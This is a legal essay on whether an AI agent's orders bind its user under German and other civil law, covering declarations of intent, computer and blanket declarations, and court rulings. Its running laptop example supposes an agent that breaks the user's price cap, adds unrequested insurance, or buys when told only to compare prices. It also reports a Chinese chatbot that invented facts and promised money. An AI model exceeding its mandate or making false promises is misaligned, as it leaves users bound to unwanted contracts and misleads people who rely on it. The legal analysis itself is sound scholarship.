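# When an AI agent's commitments bind its user under civil law

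## What binds a person to a contract in civil law

In the civil-law systems of continental Europe, and in the many countries with similar codes, a person enters a contract by declaring an intention to do so. German lawyers call the statement or act that expresses this intention a declaration of intent (*Willenserklärung*). Offers and acceptances are both examples. Computers have transmitted such declarations for decades, but an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, can also determine their content, including the product, seller, price and extras. The user, meaning the person or company in whose name the agent contracts, may learn the terms only afterwards. Courts and scholars then have to decide whose declaration it was and whether it binds the user.

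An ordinary purchase shows the difficulty. A user tells an agent: "Buy me a laptop for work, at most €1,200." The agent searches, picks a shop and places an order through the user's account. The seller sees that order and nothing else. The instruction, with its purpose and its price cap, stays between the user and the agent. Five things might happen:

1. The agent buys a suitable laptop for €1,150.
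2. The agent buys a gaming laptop for €1,150, which keeps within the words of the instruction but defeats its purpose.
3. The agent buys a suitable laptop for €1,900.
4. The agent buys a suitable laptop within the cap and adds insurance at €15 a month, which nobody asked for.
5. The user had asked only for a comparison of laptops, and the agent buys one anyway.

These cases look the same to the seller, who in each one receives an order from a real account for goods at the listed price. They differ on the user's side, which civil law has traditionally considered first.

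### The declaration of intent and its elements

A contract is the most familiar kind of juridical act (*Rechtsgeschäft*), a category that also includes wills and notices of termination. According to *Juridical Act* (Schmidt 2012), the core of every such act is a declaration by which one or more parties intend to produce a legal effect. The law gives the declaration that effect because they intended it. Other acts have legal consequences regardless of intent. For example, a creditor who demands payment puts the debtor in default even if the creditor did not intend that.

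The drafters of the German Civil Code (the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* or BGB, in force since 1900) defined a juridical act as a private declaration of intent aimed at a legal result, which occurs because the person wills it. Konertz and Schönhof (2020) quote this definition in *Das technische Phänomen „Künstliche Intelligenz“ im allgemeinen Zivilrecht*, a book on AI in German private law. Schmidt shows that the concept spread well beyond Germany, and that the Greek, Polish, Portuguese and Russian codes contain general rules on juridical acts. The French, Swiss and Italian codes mostly regulate contracts directly, but scholars in France and Italy still use the concept. German arguments about declarations therefore apply fairly well in other civil law countries, even where the statutory rules differ.

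A declaration has an outward element and an inner one. The BGB does not list these elements, but scholars infer them from its provisions on interpretation and on defective declarations, as Müller (2023) explains in *Der Einsatz Digitaler Agenten im Rechtsverkehr*.

The outward element is conduct that looks, to an outside observer, like an attempt to bring about a legal result. It need not include a formal statement. Neuner's *Was ist eine Willenserklärung?* gives the example of a passenger who gets into a taxi and names a destination. An invitation to dinner or a bare report of fact does not qualify, and silence normally has no meaning. Müller thinks that an agent's messages easily meet this low standard, because a message only has to suggest to an outsider that the user means to contract. An order for a €1,900 laptop does that as well as an order for a €1,150 one.

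German doctrine distinguishes three mental elements. The first is the will to act at all (*Handlungswille*), which is missing in a sleepwalker or a person whose hand another person moves by force. The second is declaration awareness (*Erklärungsbewusstsein*), which means knowing that one's conduct counts as legally relevant. In the classic example, the Trier wine auction, a visitor raises a hand in greeting without realizing that the gesture looks like a bid. The third is transaction intent (*Geschäftswille*), the will to conclude this particular transaction. A buyer who types the wrong quantity knows that an order is going out but has no transaction intent for that quantity.

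Of the three, only the will to act is indispensable under the prevailing view. A person without transaction intent has still made a declaration, though the rules on mistake may allow the person to avoid (cancel) it. German courts also accept a declaration made without declaration awareness if the person could have foreseen and prevented the misunderstanding with ordinary care. Müller, however, reports wide agreement that a declaration formed in the regular way always needs declaration awareness. The two accounts are consistent if the courts' rule covers people who carelessly made a declaration without realizing it.

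Neuner disputes the prevailing view on both points. He finds no basis in the BGB for a merely negligent declaration, and he would drop the will to act as a requirement. If someone slumps over a keyboard and thereby clicks on "order", the prevailing view distinguishes between a person who fainted, who lacked the will to act and so made no declaration, and one who had an epileptic seizure, whose declaration exists but is void under § 105(2) BGB. Neuner thinks this distinction is pointless. He thinks the test should be whether the person was able to control the conduct, since people answer for many things they did not want to do, such as knocking over a vase. Basing the test on ability rather than will also helps the argument that users should be bound by what their agents do.

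When the user places the laptop order by hand, the three inner elements distinguish the outcomes fairly well. A user who deliberately clicks on a gaming laptop has transaction intent for that machine, even if it is a bad choice. Someone who misreads €1,900 as €1,190 lacks transaction intent for the actual price, and someone who ticks the insurance box by a slip of the mouse lacks it for the insurance. A user who presses "buy" thinking the button opens a comparison lacks declaration awareness. When an agent places the order, there is no click by the user to examine.

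### Three theories of why a declaration binds

German scholars have argued since the mid-nineteenth century about why a declaration binds the person who makes it. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, whose 1840 treatise gave the will theory its decisive form, held that a declaration binds because the person intends to be bound. Under this theory, a person who had no such intention, or expressed it defectively, owes nothing. Applied strictly, the theory would free the user from the €1,900 laptop and the insurance, and the seller would bear a loss it could not have foreseen.

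Critics at the time raised this objection, arguing that commerce cannot function if every buyer may appeal to a private intention. They developed the declaration theory, under which, as Schmidt summarises it, the binding force rests also, or even mainly, on the other side's reasonable reliance on the declaration. Under this theory, a seller could enforce all five orders, provided that they count as the user's declarations.

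The drafters of the BGB were able to leave the dispute open because they wrote a separate rule for each familiar way in which will and declaration differ. Under § 116, a declaration is valid even if its maker secretly did not mean it, which fits the declaration theory. Under § 118, a declaration that its maker did not mean seriously, and expected others to recognise as such, is void, which fits the will theory. The rules on mistake in §§ 119 to 122 compromise between the two theories. The declaration is valid at first and the mistaken party may avoid it, but must then generally pay reliance damages, which put the counterparty where it would be had it never relied on the contract. Neuner concludes that the dispute is obsolete wherever the code fixes the consequences, since a general theory that contradicts the statute is wrong.

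His point holds for the defects the drafters had in mind. They had no reason to provide for an order whose content no human had decided, and the underlying reasons matter again in a gap like that.

Later scholars proposed a third account, the validity theory (*Geltungstheorie*). Müller describes it as a mixture of the two older theories that gives priority to a declaration's objective meaning when the declaration must reach a recipient. In Konertz and Schönhof's version, a declaration puts into force a will that the person has already formed and informs at least one other person of that will. The requirement that the will already be formed causes difficulty when an agent chooses the laptop three hours after the user has logged off, though not when a person sends a letter or an email.

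In the first half of the twentieth century, some German lawyers argued that mass transactions such as boarding a tram created "factual contracts" through conduct alone. On this view, the contracts required no declaration of intent, so the rules on capacity and mistake did not apply. According to Schmidt, the doctrine appeared even in some decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, before critics persuaded the profession that it was incompatible with self-determination. Lawyers now treat boarding the tram as a tacit declaration of intent. This history may help explain why most German proposals for AI agents try to find a declaration of intent rather than dispense with one.

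### Interpretation from the recipient's standpoint

A court must establish what a declaration means before comparing it with the declarant's will. Under § 133 BGB, the interpreter must look for the real will rather than cling to the literal words. Under § 157, courts read contracts as good faith requires, with regard to customary practice. The two provisions set competing standards, and which one takes priority depends on whether somebody else relied on the declaration. Usually nobody relies on a testament, so the testator's real will governs. An order has a recipient, so courts read it as an honest recipient in that position could understand it.

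However, if the recipient understood what the other party meant, that meaning prevails over the words. In a case before the Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme court at the time, two merchants used the Norwegian word *Haakjöringsköd*, which means shark meat, when both meant whale meat, so the contract was for whale meat. Neuner gives the example of a subscriber who names the wrong law journal when cancelling a subscription. A dealer who supplies this customer with only one journal must realise which one the customer means. Under a similar rule in the UN sales convention, a party's intention governs if the other side knew of it or could not have been unaware of it.

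The recipient's standpoint can also favour the customer. In another of Neuner's examples, a website advertises a free download in bold type and mentions a charge of €0.49 a minute in small print. A visitor who clicks on "Yes, continue!" has not agreed to pay, because an honest operator could only understand the click as a wish to go on using the site for free. Some declarations remain ambiguous even after interpretation. An order for "two rooms with three beds" is void if nothing in the circumstances shows how many beds the guest wants.

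In the laptop order, this standpoint works heavily against the user. A seller who receives an order for a €1,900 laptop can understand it in only one way. The same goes for the gaming laptop, the insurance and the purchase that should have been a comparison. Each order has a clear meaning, and in four of the five cases that meaning is not what the user wanted. Interpretation cannot add a price cap that the seller never saw. It might add the cap if the agent had copied the instruction into the order's comment field, since a seller who reads "at most €1,200" beside a price of €1,900 can hardly claim to have seen no problem with the order.

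### Issue and receipt

A declaration to someone who is not present takes effect once the declarant has issued it and it has reached the recipient. Goods displayed in an online shop are usually only an invitation to make offers. The agent's order is then the offer, and the contract forms when the seller accepts it.

Receipt is the easier step. Under § 130 BGB, a declaration takes effect on receipt, which occurs once it has entered the recipient's sphere of control and the recipient can normally be expected to take note of it, whether or not anyone has read it. Konertz and Schönhof compare an autonomous system to a letterbox, so on their view a seller's acceptance reaches the user when it reaches the agent, even if the user never checks.

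It is harder to establish that the user issued a declaration. The declarant must have done everything necessary for it to take effect, and the Federal Court of Justice and many scholars add that the declarant must have done so willingly. The standard counterexample is a draft letter that a secretary posts by mistake while its author is still thinking it over. Neuner points out that the original legislature considered this requirement self-evident, and that a much later legislature illustrated it with a computer's "send" command triggered without the owner's will. Some writers make an exception where the author could have foreseen and prevented the dispatch. An agent's purchase when the user asked only for a comparison is much like the posted draft, since the user never released an order. Neuner would not let the seller demand performance in such cases, but he would make a person who knowingly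 created the risk pay reliance damages, even without fault. It is debatable whether a user knowingly creates that risk by giving an agent access to a shopping account.

A further problem arises if the user dies before the order is sent. Under § 130(2), a declaration stays effective if its author dies or loses capacity after issuing it. Suppose a user programs a computer on Monday to send an order on Wednesday, and dies on Tuesday. If issuing a declaration includes sending it, the order fails. Konertz and Schönhof prefer to treat the declaration as issued once the user has done their part and a tool takes care of the rest. That is sensible for a finished order waiting in a queue, but if an agent chooses which laptop to order only on Wednesday, the user had no declaration to issue on Monday.

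### When the system also forms the content

The traditional elements work as long as a system only records and transmits what a person has decided. Konertz and Schönhof treat a voice assistant that correctly takes down an order as an input device, legally no different from a keyboard. The elements can also deal with the assistant's errors, because the message can still be compared with what the person decided. If the assistant orders the wrong item, the speaker lacks transaction intent but has made a declaration. If it mistakes a command to switch on the light for a purchase and asks for no confirmation, they conclude that there is no declaration, because the speaker neither knew nor could have known that an order was going out.

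An agent that decides for itself what to order removes this point of comparison. Konertz and Schönhof examine a system that predicts what its owner will need and buys it. The outward elements of a declaration are present, but the owner does nothing when the system generates the order, so the will to act is missing. They argue that this will cannot be found in the earlier act of switching the system on, because switching it on would then itself have to look like a declaration, and someone who sees a person plug in a refrigerator with an ordering function does not normally see an offer to buy milk. The requirement that a declaration be issued is not met either, because nobody can intend to send a declaration they do not know exists. Konertz and Schönhof therefore find no valid declaration in most such cases, even if the owner is delighted with the purchase, and they concede that this is unsatisfactory.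 A seller who has already delivered would have to reclaim the goods under the law of unjust enrichment.

They are more lenient towards systems that only accept offers. A seller's system that accepts or rejects incoming orders carries out the seller's general will to accept orders, so if it accepts an order from the wrong customer, the seller lacks only transaction intent. This leniency ends when the system starts to negotiate, because an acceptance with changed terms counts as a new offer under § 150(2) BGB.

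Müller sets a lower threshold for the will to act. Drawing on Neuner's argument that being able to control one's conduct is enough, he finds that a user shows sufficient will by starting the agent, because the user is responsible for the process from then on. He also thinks that starting an agent equipped for commercial dealings suggests to an outside observer a will to contract. He is uncertain, however, whether a general declaration awareness at the start can cover every later message, and he considers this even less plausible when a message emerges from the interaction of several agents.

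The laptop order is a stronger case for binding the user than the refrigerator. The user explicitly asked for a purchase and gave the agent access to an account, and Konertz and Schönhof allow exceptions for systems that a user has deliberately configured to place orders. In the first four outcomes the user knew that a contract would follow, and so had general declaration awareness; only the user who wanted a comparison lacked it. None of the five had transaction intent for the particular machine, but German law can do without that. The remaining obstacle is that the user made only the instruction to the agent, while the contract depends on the order sent to the seller. The instruction mentioned €1,200, and the order mentioned €1,900 in the worst case.

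The lecture abstract *Consensus without will?* goes further, arguing that people who use AI agents to form contracts deliberately leave the decision to the system, so there is no actual will behind the contract for an interpreter to find. That is right about the choice of this particular laptop, but less convincing about the user's instruction, which expresses a will, though a rather general one. If the agent buys a suitable laptop for €1,150, the order matches that will, and it matters little that the user didn't choose the specific machine, but if the agent pays €1,900, the order contradicts the only will that anyone can find.

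## Computer declarations: fixed rules as the user's own declaration

German lawyers were attributing machine output to people long before AI agents existed. They call a declaration that a system produces and sends under rules fixed beforehand a computer declaration (*Computererklärung*), and they treat it as the operator's own. If an agent's laptop order is a computer declaration, the user has legally placed the order, without any special theory of attribution. Whether it is one depends on how much of a declaration the rules must fix in advance.

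### From vending machines to data processing

The oldest version of the idea predates the BGB. The jurist Biermann argued that anyone who sets up a machine that dispenses chocolate or a small bottle of perfume for a coin makes a complete offer to the public. If the machine were only an invitation to make offers, inserting the coin would be the offer, and nobody would be there to accept it. In his account, the machine holds a finished declaration for every portion it contains. Müller observes that this has little to do with information processing, since the machine merely releases goods. The operator knows the terms of every contract before anyone inserts a coin.

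Punched-card machines, which sorted and combined records, raised harder questions. In 1957 Susat and Stolzenburg asked how their use affected legal documents such as tax notices and company accounts. They doubted that declarations made with such machines had the same legal quality as ordinary ones, and thought the law needed a new concept of the declaration of intent because of the machines' inhuman memory and ability to combine records. According to Müller, they never developed this into a firm legal argument.

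Köhler took a more conservative view in a 1982 essay on automated legal transactions. He examined the data-processing systems that companies had begun to use, which assemble each declaration from a program, stored data and whatever someone enters about the case, rather than issuing one prepared in advance. An insurer's computer might, for example, work out a premium from a driver's age and car, and print a policy that no employee has read. Köhler argued that the computer makes no autonomous decisions, although to an outsider it seems to decide whether there is a contract and on what terms. It performs logical operations in a sequence that the operator laid down, rather like an assistant filling in a form that the employer has already signed. He therefore regarded the result as the operator's own declaration, which takes effect on issue and receipt like any other. Clemens, writing in 1985,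 gave the computer a smaller role, that of merely transporting a declaration that a human had produced.

### Köhler's two conditions

As Müller reconstructs the theory, Köhler attributes a machine's output to the operator on two conditions:

1. The finished declaration must be fully traceable to the operator's will. This is normally so if the operator has a precise idea of which data, entered into the chosen program, will lead to which declaration.
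2. The operator must control when the declaration goes out. By releasing it, the operator adopts the content that the machine has produced.

The condition on content is that the user can predict what the program will declare for a given set of facts. An insurer need not know who will apply for a policy tomorrow, but it must know what premium the program will give a 24-year-old with a particular car. If wrong data, a faulty program or a typing error produces a different premium, Köhler still treats it as the insurer's declaration, though the insurer may be able to avoid it. The predictable result is therefore also the standard for telling an error from normal operation.

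Müller thinks it is unclear how Köhler would have decided a case in which an operator released a declaration without knowing exactly how its content came about. Although such cases hardly arose in 1982, they are normal with AI agents, whose users can start and stop them but usually cannot predict what they will write.

### Networked systems and the general will

Köhler's operator started the process and decided when the result went out, but an online shop that confirms orders automatically has no such person. Later writers therefore extended the theory to systems that transmit declarations without any human taking part or even knowing. Penné (2024), in *Die analoge Anwendung von § 305c Abs. 2 BGB auf die Auslegung*, a dissertation on how to interpret automated declarations, defines them as declarations that a computer program generates automatically from data that someone entered earlier.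 She writes that only a human can form a legally relevant will, but that a human need not produce or issue every declaration. The program acts on settings that a person chose, so the declarant is whoever uses the program. Her examples include ticket machines, "smart" printers and the automatic acceptances of online shops.

Some critics objected that an operator who knows nothing of a message cannot have transaction intent for it. Defenders of the doctrine replied that a general declaration awareness and a "general will" (*genereller Wille*) are enough. On their account, the operator forms this will when setting up the program, and the system completes the declaration at the appropriate moment, following fixed rules and choosing among fixed options. They therefore treat programming and sending as two stages of one extended act.

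The objection has limited force under the prevailing view, which does not require transaction intent for a declaration to exist. Menke takes it more seriously in his dissertation, *Auslegung von Willenserklärungen und Verträgen im automatisierten Geschäftsverkehr*. He agrees that anyone who automates their dealings lacks a concrete transaction intent for each declaration. He considers an abstract transaction intent, which can cover many declarations at once, both sufficient and necessary. He rejects attribution on purely objective grounds because the BGB grants contractual claims to give effect to people's own choices.

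Konertz and Schönhof illustrate what the relaxed doctrine covers with a buyer who sets up a program to offer €20 for an item, raise the offer by €1 after each refusal, and stop at €25. The buyer has formed six declarations in advance without knowing which of them the program will send. If the seller refuses €20, €21 and €22 and accepts €23, the contract is for €23, even if the buyer slept through the whole exchange. The program never sent the offers of €24 and €25, but this does not affect the validity of the others.

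The buyer doesn't know the value of *n* in advance because it depends on the seller. Anyone who knows the rule and the seller's replies can calculate the next offer, so the program satisfies Köhler's condition on content. It satisfies the condition on timing only in a looser sense, because the buyer chose the event that triggers each bid but the seller determines when it occurs. If a bug made the program offer €26, the offer would still be the buyer's, and the buyer would have to rely on the rules on mistake to challenge it.

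The seller sees none of this and may well think the program is haggling. Konertz and Schönhof find it slightly inconsistent that German law treats the program as a tool but would treat a human messenger who worked through the same list as a representative. Whether a person counts as a messenger or a representative depends on how the role looks to the other side, and this person would appear to have discretion.

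### Two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice

Two judgments show how the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) handles contracts of this kind. In BGH (2001), known as the *ricardo.de* case, a man who sold re-imported cars as a sideline put a new VW Passat up for auction on a website in July 1999. He set the starting price at 10 DM, chose the bidding steps and the length of the auction, and set no reserve price. To release the page, he had to click on a prepared statement that he accepted, as of that moment, the highest valid bid. The auction ran for five days, and the highest bid, 26,350 DM, came eight seconds before the end. The seller refused to deliver, saying that there was no contract yet, but offered the car for about 39,000 DM.

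A court in Münster sided with the seller, an appeal court in Hamm with the bidder, and the BGH upheld the appeal court. The special rule on auctions in § 156 BGB did not apply, since nobody had accepted the winning bid as that rule requires (the BGH took the same view of eBay auctions in its *Urteil vom 24. August 2016* (2016)). A contract still arose under the ordinary rules on offer and acceptance. The court did not decide whether the seller had made an offer or had accepted the winning bid in advance, because the result was the same. His declaration was precise enough even though he could not know who the buyer would be, because only one person could be the highest bidder within the period. It also did not matter whether he realized he was binding himself, because he could have foreseen and avoided this with ordinary care.

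The seller was thus bound to a price, a buyer and a moment of sale that he did not know when he clicked. But he knew the rule that would determine them, as with the bidding program. He could also have protected himself by setting a reserve price, because the website's terms made bids below it invalid. The judgment is good support for the general will in systems with fixed rules. It provides less support in the case of AI agents, because the seller himself clicked on the statement and the website had no choice to make about the sale.

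In the second case, a man used an airline's website on September 7, 2009, to book return flights from Dresden via Frankfurt to Larnaca for two people. He did not yet know who would accompany him, so he entered "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") as both the first name and the surname of the second passenger. The page carried a notice that names could not be changed after booking and had to match the passenger's identity document. The airline's system sent a confirmation the same day and debited €365.42 for both passengers. When the man telephoned with the missing name, the airline told him that he could only cancel and book again. He flew alone, then sued for the second fare and for the compensation that EU law gives passengers who are denied boarding.

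Two Dresden courts dismissed his claim. In *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012), the Federal Court of Justice awarded him the second fare of €182.71 and €36.20 in legal costs, with interest, but no compensation. It found that no contract had ever existed for the second passenger, so the airline had no right to the fare and the man had no confirmed booking.

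The customer had entered "noch unbekannt", and the airline's system had confirmed a seat for "Mr. Noch unbekannt". The court refused to rely on this match in wording. It held that the person or company using a computer system, not the system itself, makes and receives the declarations. Their meaning therefore depends on how a human addressee may understand them in good faith, not on how the system is likely to process them. A human at the airline would have understood that the customer wanted to name his companion later. The customer could see from the notice that the airline did not grant this right, and he had no reason to read an automatic confirmation as an exception. The airline had chosen not to install a check on names because of the cost, but this did not make the automatic confirmation a form of consent.

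The court also accepted that an automatic message can be an acceptance if it announces that the company will carry out the order without reservation. An earlier case about a wrongly priced notebook had involved such a message. The airline avoided a contract because a reasonable customer would not have understood its confirmation as a "yes" to that particular request, not because a computer wrote the confirmation. The contract failed only because the airline had not accepted the request, a point Menke stresses against commentators who conclude that any entry a booking form was not designed for is invalid.

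Under the ruling, the declarant is the person who uses a computer system as a means of communication. That seems broad enough to include an AI agent's user. But the airline's system only repeated what a customer had typed, so the judges did not have to decide whether a system that composes an order itself is still a means of communication.

### From rules to goals

Müller thinks that the doctrine does not extend to agents. He argues that a company that installs an ordinary program wants help expressing decisions it has already made, whereas someone who deploys an agent also wants it to make the decisions. A trading agent, for instance, receives a strategy and carries it out by choosing which securities to buy and sell. Its user sets parameters and can predict a general tendency, but not any particular order. The user cannot predict the timing either, having deliberately left it to the agent.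 High-frequency trading would be impossible if someone had to settle each order and its timing beforehand.

Suppose the buyer in the bidding example instead tells an agent to get the item for as little as possible and to pay no more than €25. The agent might open at €12, mention a competitor's price, wait two days, or offer to buy two items for €40. The buyer has still set a ceiling but no longer a formula, so even with a complete record of the seller's replies, the buyer could not calculate the next offer. Köhler's condition on content is therefore not met. His condition on timing is not met either, even in its looser form, because no event that the buyer chose triggers the next message.

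Müller raises a related objection to the general will. Its defenders could say that the operator's will took definite shape during programming and that the system only assembled the parts afterwards. Müller replies that an agent's user goes through no such stage, because the agent generates the content after it is switched on, from knowledge it has acquired itself. The user can still switch the agent off before it places the order, but Müller doubts that this power can replace the missing decision about content.

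He and Konertz and Schönhof also object that if switching on an agent already counts as the decisive expression of will, its user loses much the same protection that sellers have when they display goods. A shop display is usually only an invitation to make offers, which protects sellers from contracts with customers they have not chosen, or for more goods than they can supply. An agent may pick a seller its user would have rejected, or order something the user cannot afford. The objection is weaker where a user has asked for a purchase from any suitable shop, because that user has knowingly given up the choice of seller.

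The argument from a general will is strongest for trading systems. A firm that starts an autonomous trading system neither knows nor can foresee its individual orders, but the system will certainly place some, because that is its only purpose. Kollmann concludes that the firm has sufficient declaration awareness. Müller accepts that one can argue this for trading, though he finds no concrete transaction intent there either. He doubts that the argument extends to agents for which contracts are incidental, or whose users cannot tell beforehand whether a task will involve a contract.

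This concession weakens Müller's conclusion that a general will is incompatible with the existing doctrine of declarations. He also accepts that starting the system shows enough will to act. If the trading firm has declaration awareness as well, it lacks only transaction intent, which a declaration does not require. For agents whose whole job is to conclude contracts, his remaining objection is that the firm's awareness is too unspecific, but whether it must be specific is disputed.

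This kind of general will, however, differs from the one that supports the bidding program. The buyer with the program has authorized six known offers, while the trading firm has authorized whatever the system does, perhaps within a limit. One can defend binding the firm on the ground that it chose this arrangement and profits from it, but that argument rests on the risk the firm took on rather than on what it wanted.

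### Systems that only accept offers

Konertz and Schönhof are lenient towards systems that only accept offers because they compare them to an ordinary automatic reply that accepts every incoming order. The seller has expressed a will to accept by setting up the reply, and German courts recognize the contract. A seller might instead install a learning system that decides whether to accept, for instance based on the customer's creditworthiness. Nobody wrote or can fully explain this system's rules, but Konertz and Schönhof regard them as more complex versions of the automatic reply's rule, produced by training instead of by a programmer.

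Mistakes by such a system also do limited damage. If it wrongly declines an order, the seller can still accept in time, for example by delivering the goods. Konertz and Schönhof warn that this account is greatly simplified, and they limit it to systems whose only purpose is to accept.

Their argument works because an acceptance adds no terms. The customer's offer specifies the goods and the price, usually copied from the seller's website, and the system answers yes or no. A system that negotiates, for example by replying "yes, but for €50 more", adds terms that the seller has not seen. If the customer also uses a negotiating system, no human settles the terms on either side.

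The labels "offer" and "acceptance" should not decide everything. An agent that buys a listed laptop makes the offer, even though the shop wrote every term. If the shop's listing were a binding offer, the same click would be an acceptance. Konertz and Schönhof say that an autonomous ordering system would have the same lack of will in that situation too. The seller's system is different because it answers only offers that its operator invited, on terms its operator knows, while a buyer's agent searches a whole market.

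### A recent judgment from China

A Chinese court has considered whether a company is bound by a promise its AI system made. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about admission to a university. The chatbot invented a campus, repeated the claim when the user objected, and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. When shown the university's admissions material, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the developer's first defense was that the promise was not a declaration of intent attributable to the developer.

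The court agreed and dismissed the claim. According to Sixth Tone, the court found that an AI lacks civil subject status and so cannot "independently make legally binding expressions of intent". The court added that the developer had not authorized the system to express intent on its behalf. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates the judgment to January 2026 (CTILS gives December 2025) and says it became final because neither side appealed.

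The AI's lack of civil status cannot decide such cases alone, because a ticket machine has no civil status either and its operator still has to honor the ticket. The lack of authorization from the developer matters more, and it fits the theory of computer declarations well. The developer had set up the system to provide information and generate text, with no rule under which it would promise money, so no general will covered the promise. A user who tells an agent to buy a laptop and gives it access to a shopping account is in a very different position, so the Hangzhou judgment gives that user little help, except perhaps where the agent was only supposed to compare prices.

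### The laptop order as a computer declaration

The user could have bought the laptop with a simple script that orders one unit of a named model from a named shop as soon as its price falls to €1,200 or below. The resulting order would be a computer declaration under any of the accounts above. The user has chosen its trigger and knows its terms in advance, except for the exact price, whose upper limit the user also knows. The script cannot pick a gaming laptop instead. If it misreads a price and orders at €1,900, the order is still the user's declaration, though a defective one.

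The instruction "Buy me a laptop for work, at most €1,200" specifies only a type of product, a purpose and a maximum price. If Köhler's conditions are read strictly, none of the agent's orders counts as the user's own declaration, not even one for a suitable laptop at €1,150, because the user could not have said which laptop the agent would buy, where or when. Denying this contract helps neither the user, who has what they wanted, nor the seller, who has made a sale. Relying on the general will gives a better result here, since the order matches the instruction.

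The gaming laptop for €1,150 probably falls under the same general will, which covered laptops up to €1,200. It is unsuitable for work, but that concerns the user's purpose, which the seller never learned. Menke would not require the seller to investigate how far the user's abstract will supports the order, though he would let users make the basis of the system's calculation relevant by stating it in the declaration.

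The €1,900 laptop is more difficult because it only partly resembles the bidding program that offers €26 by mistake. The price cap is the one part of the user's instruction that works like a fixed rule, and anyone can check whether the agent broke it. That is a reason to treat the order, like the mistaken bid, as the user's own but defective. But the program's operator had at least approved the procedure that produced the bids, whereas the laptop user approved no procedure, and the only price instruction they gave excluded this order.

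The user's will covers the order only if it is described more abstractly, as a will to buy a laptop or to buy whatever the agent orders. The insurance at €15 a month requires the second description, because the user never considered insurance. But a will described that broadly covers every possible order, so it doesn't explain why this one binds the user. The result is hard to distinguish from the purely objective attribution that Menke rejects.

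None of these descriptions fits the user who asked only for a comparison, because that user fixed no rule for buying and had no general will to buy. The rule on carelessness in *ricardo.de* does not clearly help the seller either, because it concerned a man who had himself clicked a statement of acceptance. The user here made no statement to the shop and, at most, left an agent with access to an account that could place orders.

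## Blanket declarations: signing before the terms are filled in

The theory of computer declarations fits most AI agents badly because users cannot predict what their agents will declare. German law, however, has long held people to terms they could not have predicted when they signed a paper form. Someone who signs an incomplete form and gives it to another person to fill in issues a blanket declaration (*Blanketterklärung*) and may have to honour whatever that person writes. Several German scholars think a user does much the same by switching on an agent.

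### Completing a signed form

Robers (2026), in *Rechtsgeschäftliche Blankette*, defines the classical blank as a document that the issuer signs while the text above the signature is incomplete or missing, and then hands to someone else to complete. A power of attorney without limits and a contract signed unread are both already complete, so neither is a blank. Someone who signs a contract without reading it could have looked up its terms, whereas the missing terms of a blank do not exist yet when it is signed.

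*白紙書面の濫用補充と交付者の法的責任* (Usui 臼井 2016), a Japanese study of the German law on misused blanks, gives the example of an owner of used shop fittings who signs a contract of sale with the price left blank and hands it to an employee, with instructions to get at least €12,000. The employee does not tell the buyer about this minimum, can get only €11,500, and writes that figure in. The minimum price, like the €1,200 cap in the laptop order, is a limit that the other party does not know about.

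The employee has authority to fill in the form (*Ausfüllungsbefugnis*), which the signer usually grants by handing it over. The legal nature of this authority is disputed. The employee does more than a messenger, who only delivers a finished declaration. But the employee is not obviously a representative either. A representative makes their own declaration in someone else's name, and this contract carries only the owner's signature. On one widespread view, filling in the gaps is a purely factual act, and the completed document is the signer's own declaration. If the employee follows the instructions, the classification matters little in practice, because the contract binds the owner either way.

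German lawyers also distinguish between open and hidden blanks. A blank is open if the counterparty knows, or ought to know, that someone other than the signer completed the document, and hidden if the counterparty has no way of telling. Nearly all disputes concern hidden blanks. Usui cites a German author who, as of 2007, had found no judgment on the misuse of an open one. People who ignore the signer's instructions rarely do so in front of the counterparty, who might call the signer to check.

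When an agent orders a laptop, the order usually resembles a hidden blank, because it comes from the user's account and the seller cannot see who chose the laptop. If the agent identifies itself as an agent, the order is closer to an open blank.

### Forms completed against instructions

German courts have changed how they treat misused blanks. In the postcard case of 1922, the Reichsgericht held that a business that allows important messages to go out on pre-printed postcards or blank forms does so at its own risk. The business must supervise their use, and if supervision fails, its only remedy is usually to avoid the declaration for mistake. As Usui explains, this approach treated the completed text as the signer's declaration and the unwanted content as an ordinary error. A signer who avoided the contract would owe only reliance damages. However, no signer in the cases before the Reichsgericht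 had tried to avoid the contract, so the court's remarks on avoidance did not decide any of those cases.

The leading decision is the Federal Court of Justice's judgment of 11 July 1963 (BGHZ 40, 65). A man wanted to buy a new car with a loan that the dealer would arrange. He signed a blank loan application and left it with the dealer, who filled it in contrary to their agreement and sent it to the lender. The lender wrote to the buyer accepting the application, paid the money to the dealer, and sued the buyer for repayment after the dealer went bankrupt. Two courts dismissed the claim because the dealer had no authority to complete the form in this way. The Federal Court of Justice set their decision aside and sent the case back, on the basis that the buyer and the lender had a loan contract.

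The court relied on § 172(2) BGB. Under that rule, if a representative shows a third party a written power of attorney, the authority continues in relation to that party until the principal gets the document back or has it declared void. § 173 makes an exception for third parties who knew, or should have known, that the authority had ended. The court applied the rule by analogy and held that a person who signs a blank document and hands it over must accept the completed text as their own declaration towards a counterparty acting in good faith, even if it contradicts their wishes.

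The analogy is loose. A third party who sees a power of attorney relies on the representative's authority, but the lender did not know that the dealer had needed any. It thought the buyer had written the whole application. The court acknowledged this difference but held that someone who trusts an apparently complete declaration deserves at least as much protection as someone who trusts a power of attorney. Usui finds this step somewhat forced. It is still understandable, because the buyer had chosen to trust the dealer and the lender could not have discovered the problem from the document.

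The 1963 judgment did not expressly exclude avoidance, but German lawyers soon read it that way. If the signer is liable for having created a misleading appearance, it does not matter that the signer never wanted the result. Müller describes this as the position of the courts and of current scholarship, although Neuner would allow avoidance if the signer had already made a relevant mistake when issuing the blank. In the shop fittings example, the owner could have cancelled the sale under the 1922 approach and paid for, say, the van that the buyer had hired, but must now hand over the fittings for €11,500.

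A blank may bind its signer only within limits, because a power of attorney normally states what the representative may do, whereas a blank shows at most that somebody may complete it. Claus-Wilhelm Canaris, whose work shaped the German doctrine of liability for appearances, concluded that a blank suggests authority only for transactions of the usual kind. A grain merchant's blank, for instance, would cover an average quantity of wheat. Gerd Müller (not the Müller who wrote about digital agents) added in 1981 that a blank for the purchase of modern paintings would not normally cover a Picasso. The counterparty may assume less authority when the signer has written down less. These limits suit open blanks best, since the recipient of a hidden blank cannot see that the signer left gaps.

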